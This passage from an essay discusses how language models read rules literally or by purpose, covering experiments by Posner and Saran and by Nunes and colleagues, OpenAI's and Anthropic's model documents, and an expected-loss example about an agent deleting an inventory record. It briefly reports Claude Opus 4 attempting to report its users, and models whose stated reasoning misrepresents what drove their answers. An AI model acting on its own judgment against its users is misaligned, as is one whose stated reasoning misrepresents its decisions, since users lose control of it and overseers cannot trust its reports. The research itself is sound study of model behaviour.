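A score near 50 per cent could come from guessing or from a consistent habit. Someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one. The judges seem to have leaned this way. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a blog summary that Lutzi (2023) posted, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to follow the older rule instead. Judges who were supposed to use the rule also made some mistakes, though all of them were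 right in two of the four Wyoming versions.

Posner and Saran call GPT-5 a formalist, meaning that it followed the law and ignored everything else, but following the law is not the same as reading its words literally. The words "most significant relationship" don't name a state, and a reader with only those words could argue for either state. To get the South Dakota cases right, GPT-5 had to know or work out how the doctrine treats an accident between two people from the same state. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o followed earlier decisions, which may differ greatly from the wording of the original text.

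The law can require a non-literal reading. If a town bans dogs from restaurants but its courts have long allowed guide dogs, a judge who follows the law will let a guide dog in despite the words of the ban. The accident case contains no conflict between a rule's words and its aim, so a perfect score on it can't show which of the two GPT-5 would follow.

Posner and Saran also doubt that the judges' lower score is a fault. A standard gives judges some discretion, so an apparent error may be a deliberate attempt to avoid a bad result. In the earlier war crimes research, law students followed precedent much as GPT-4o did, and Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But the accident case gives this defence limited support, since many of the judges seem to have relied on a rigid old rule rather than a flexible sense of justice.

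Posner's explanation for the models' behaviour is more relevant to instructions. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he thinks AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. Judges don't always give their real reasons in those opinions, and textbooks describe an idealised system in which judges only follow the law. If he is right, the training text would contain much more about how people say they apply rules than about how they bend them, and a model could be stricter about rules than the people who wrote that text.

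In the earlier study, Posner and Saran tried prompting the GPT model to decide like professional judges rather than students, but this tendency persisted. A principal who asks for a flexible reading may therefore not get one, although later models may respond better.

### When the words and the purpose disagree

Nunes and colleagues tested the conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose, which the accident case leaves out. In one of their stories, a restaurant owner puts up a sign saying "No Dogs Permitted" to stop unruly pets from disturbing the customers. They then use four kinds of visitor to separate the rule's wording from its purpose.

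| Who comes in | Breaks the words | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, with his unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill, with his naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve, with colleagues for a dinner meeting | No | No |

Other stories concerned vehicles in a park, shoes in a flat and the shooting of wild animals. The researchers asked 115 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the visitor "broke the rule". They put the same question to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, running each model 240 separate times. Half the participants and runs got stories that had been online for some time. The other half got matching stories that the team had written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

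Both the words and the purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model. Breaking the words of the older rules raised people's ratings by an average of 3.08 points, and the models' by between 3.08 and 4.2. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by between 1.7 and 2.56. These averages also show how the models treated the two mixed cases, because in a design with four cases like these

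rating for breaking only the words − rating for defeating only the purpose = effect of words − effect of purpose.

The smallest possible gap is therefore 3.08 − 2.56 = 0.52. On average, every model agreed more strongly that people like Derek had broken the rule than that people like Bill had.

The effects of words and purpose were more balanced in the new stories. The effect of the words fell to 2.78 points for people and to between 2.62 and 3.54 for the models, while the effect of purpose on the models rose to between 2.43 and 3.19. Nunes and colleagues had designed the two sets of stories to match, so they didn't expect these changes, and they don't know what caused them. But the words had less effect on both people and models in the new set, which is good evidence that the models weren't just repeating published answers.

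The team then tried four smaller and newer models, changed the standing instructions in four ways and reversed the scale so that 1 meant strong agreement. In every version, both the rule's words and its purpose still affected the ratings, and the words had the larger effect. The models' average ratings generally matched people's closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91. These results were much more stable than the verdicts in the insurance experiment, probably because the stories state the rule's purpose and make it obvious whether each visitor defeats it. The manager, by contrast, gave no reason for deleting the vehicles, so the agent would have to infer one.

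### Hurried people and literal models

People's own readings depend on how long they have to think. In an experiment that Flanagan and colleagues published in 2023, some participants had to judge a rule violation within four seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before judging. Those who waited gave more weight to the words. The researchers attribute this to a quick moral reaction to the case, which people can suppress given time.

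Nunes and colleagues gave models the same cases, with a reminder either that they had four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. The reminder did not change the computing time, because the models produced a single token either way. The table shows how much more often people and two of the models found a violation when someone broke only the rule's wording than when someone defeated only its purpose. The figures for people come from the same subtraction as before, and the figures for the models come from their reported answers.

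| Who judged | Four seconds (percentage points) | Fifteen seconds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 8 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71 | 74 |

Claude 3 Opus was far more literal than either the people or Gemini. After the 15-second reminder, it found a violation in 98 per cent of the cases that broke only the words and in 24 per cent of those that defeated only the purpose. For Gemini, the figures were 70 and 49 per cent. A firm that switched between these models could find the same rule applied quite differently. Both models are old, so these figures don't show how their makers' current models behave.

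The team's last experiment used more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. For most of the models, the amount of reasoning made no detectable difference to how they applied the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rules' wording somewhat less weight when it reasoned more, whereas people give it more weight when they have more time. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models apply rules fluently, much as people do, without having to work out an answer step by step.

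In a small sample, the models' written reasoning was usually about the rule's words, even in cases like Bill's monkey, and seldom referred to the rule's purpose, although the purpose clearly affected the ratings. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the models were more literal than they were. Posner makes a similar point about AI judges, whose stated reasons may not be what produced their decisions.

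These experiments are limited as evidence about agents because they asked whether someone "broke the rule". That question draws attention to the rule's wording, while deciding what to do about it brings in other considerations. A waiter can believe that Derek's guide dog breaks the rule and still show him to a table. A closer test would give a model control of the restaurant's bookings and see whether it turned Derek away, but none of the five experiments did this.

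Research on implied meaning has a similar gap. Nunes and colleagues cite 2023 studies in which models worked out what a speaker implied about as well as people did, and could tell breaking a rule from exploiting a loophole in it. But an agent that recognises a loophole may still use it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies tell their models, in published documents, to look beyond the literal words. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with the company's own safety limits above requests from developers and users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking one. The phrase covers both readings, but it doesn't settle a case where they conflict, such as that of Derek, whose dog breaks the letter of the rule but not its spirit.

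When instructions leave things out, OpenAI also expects an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent working on the inventory can therefore form a view about the trike without asking about every item, but it should be careful about deleting anything it can't restore.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the company's "intentions" for its models' values and behaviour, and describes itself as the final authority on them. When Anthropic introduced the document, it said it wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". It accepts that firm rules are more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few for especially high-stakes behaviour. But it warns that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or "when followed too rigidly".

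Anthropic also tries to explain why it wants each kind of behaviour. These explanations partly serve the purpose of a legislative record, which He and colleagues found missing from Constitutional AI. However, these passages are about how a model should read Anthropic's own document, and a model that looks for the reasons behind that document may or may not do the same with a hire firm's message.

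*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) supports the general approach, arguing that rules in natural language "cannot ever fully specify the world of what should be done". It describes two other ways to extend law to new cases: reasoning from examples, and formally setting out which similarities and differences between cases matter. The manager could easily use examples. If she wrote "delete things like the vans and keep things like the canoes", the agent could compare the trike with the vans and the canoes, and she wouldn't need to define "vehicle".

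Purposive reading also has dangers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, accepts that a model must follow the spirit of its rules and people's implicit requests to work well, and that language models are good at this. But it warns that the approach could become a problem as systems grow more capable, and compares this to Asimov's fiction, where robots draw conclusions from simple laws that their makers never intended. Claude Opus 4's attempts to report its users look like a small example. An advantage of literal reading is that a principal can more easily predict what it permits.

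These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may fall short. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

### Deciding whether to delete the trike

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of English speakers would call the delivery trike a vehicle, a little more than the share who accepted a bicycle in Tobia's survey. Suppose also that deleting the trike's record when the manager wanted to keep it does 10 units of harm, because someone has to rebuild it. Leaving the record when she wanted it gone does 2, since she can delete it later, and interrupting her with a question does 1.

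If the agent treats 0.7 as the probability that she wants the trike deleted, the average costs are

delete: 0.3 × 10 = 3

leave: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

ask: 1.

Asking has the lowest expected loss, even though most speakers would call the trike a vehicle. If the agent couldn't reach her, it should leave the trike alone. With these losses, asking is best whenever *p*, the probability that she wants the trike deleted, is between 0.5 and 0.9. The agent should leave the trike alone if *p* is lower and delete it if *p* is higher.

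The calculation is correct, but the 0.7 is the wrong number to put into it. It measures how many speakers would apply a word to a thing, and the costs depend on what one person wants done. The two are related as follows:

*p* = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*.

Here *a* is the probability that she wants the trike deleted if she would call it a vehicle, and *b* is the probability if she wouldn't. This still treats her as a speaker picked at random. If she wants to delete exactly what she would call a vehicle, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *p* is 0.7. But people often use a general word without thinking of everything it covers. She might call the trike a vehicle and still not want it deleted. If *a* were 0.5 and *b* were 0, *p* would be 0.35, and the agent should leave the trike without asking.

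What she has already told the agent can matter much more than the usage figure. The table changes only the conversation and keeps the 70 per cent figure and the costs the same. The probabilities are again invented.

| What she said earlier | *p* | Delete | Leave | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, so the agent relies on usage | 0.70 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| "We've sold the motor fleet" | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Leave |
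| "From now on we only hire out boats" | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Delete |

The losses can also change. If the agent moved the trike to an archive that she could restore it from in seconds, the loss from a mistake might be 0.5 instead of 10. At a *p* of 0.7, the average loss from archiving it would then be only 0.15, and the agent wouldn't need to interrupt her. If the inventory held forty doubtful items, the agent could ask one question about the whole group, such as whether she meant only motor vehicles.

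The agent would still need a sensible estimate of *p*. Asking itself the same question repeatedly wouldn't provide one, just as Newsom's repeated queries didn't measure the public's views. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the typical spread of ratings for a case was 1.16 points among people and under 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, even though the team had adjusted the models' temperature to match people as closely as possible. An agent that classified the trike as a vehicle in 98 of 100 runs, and took that as a 98 per cent chance that the manager wanted it deleted, would calculate an expected loss of 0.2 from deleting it and do so without asking.
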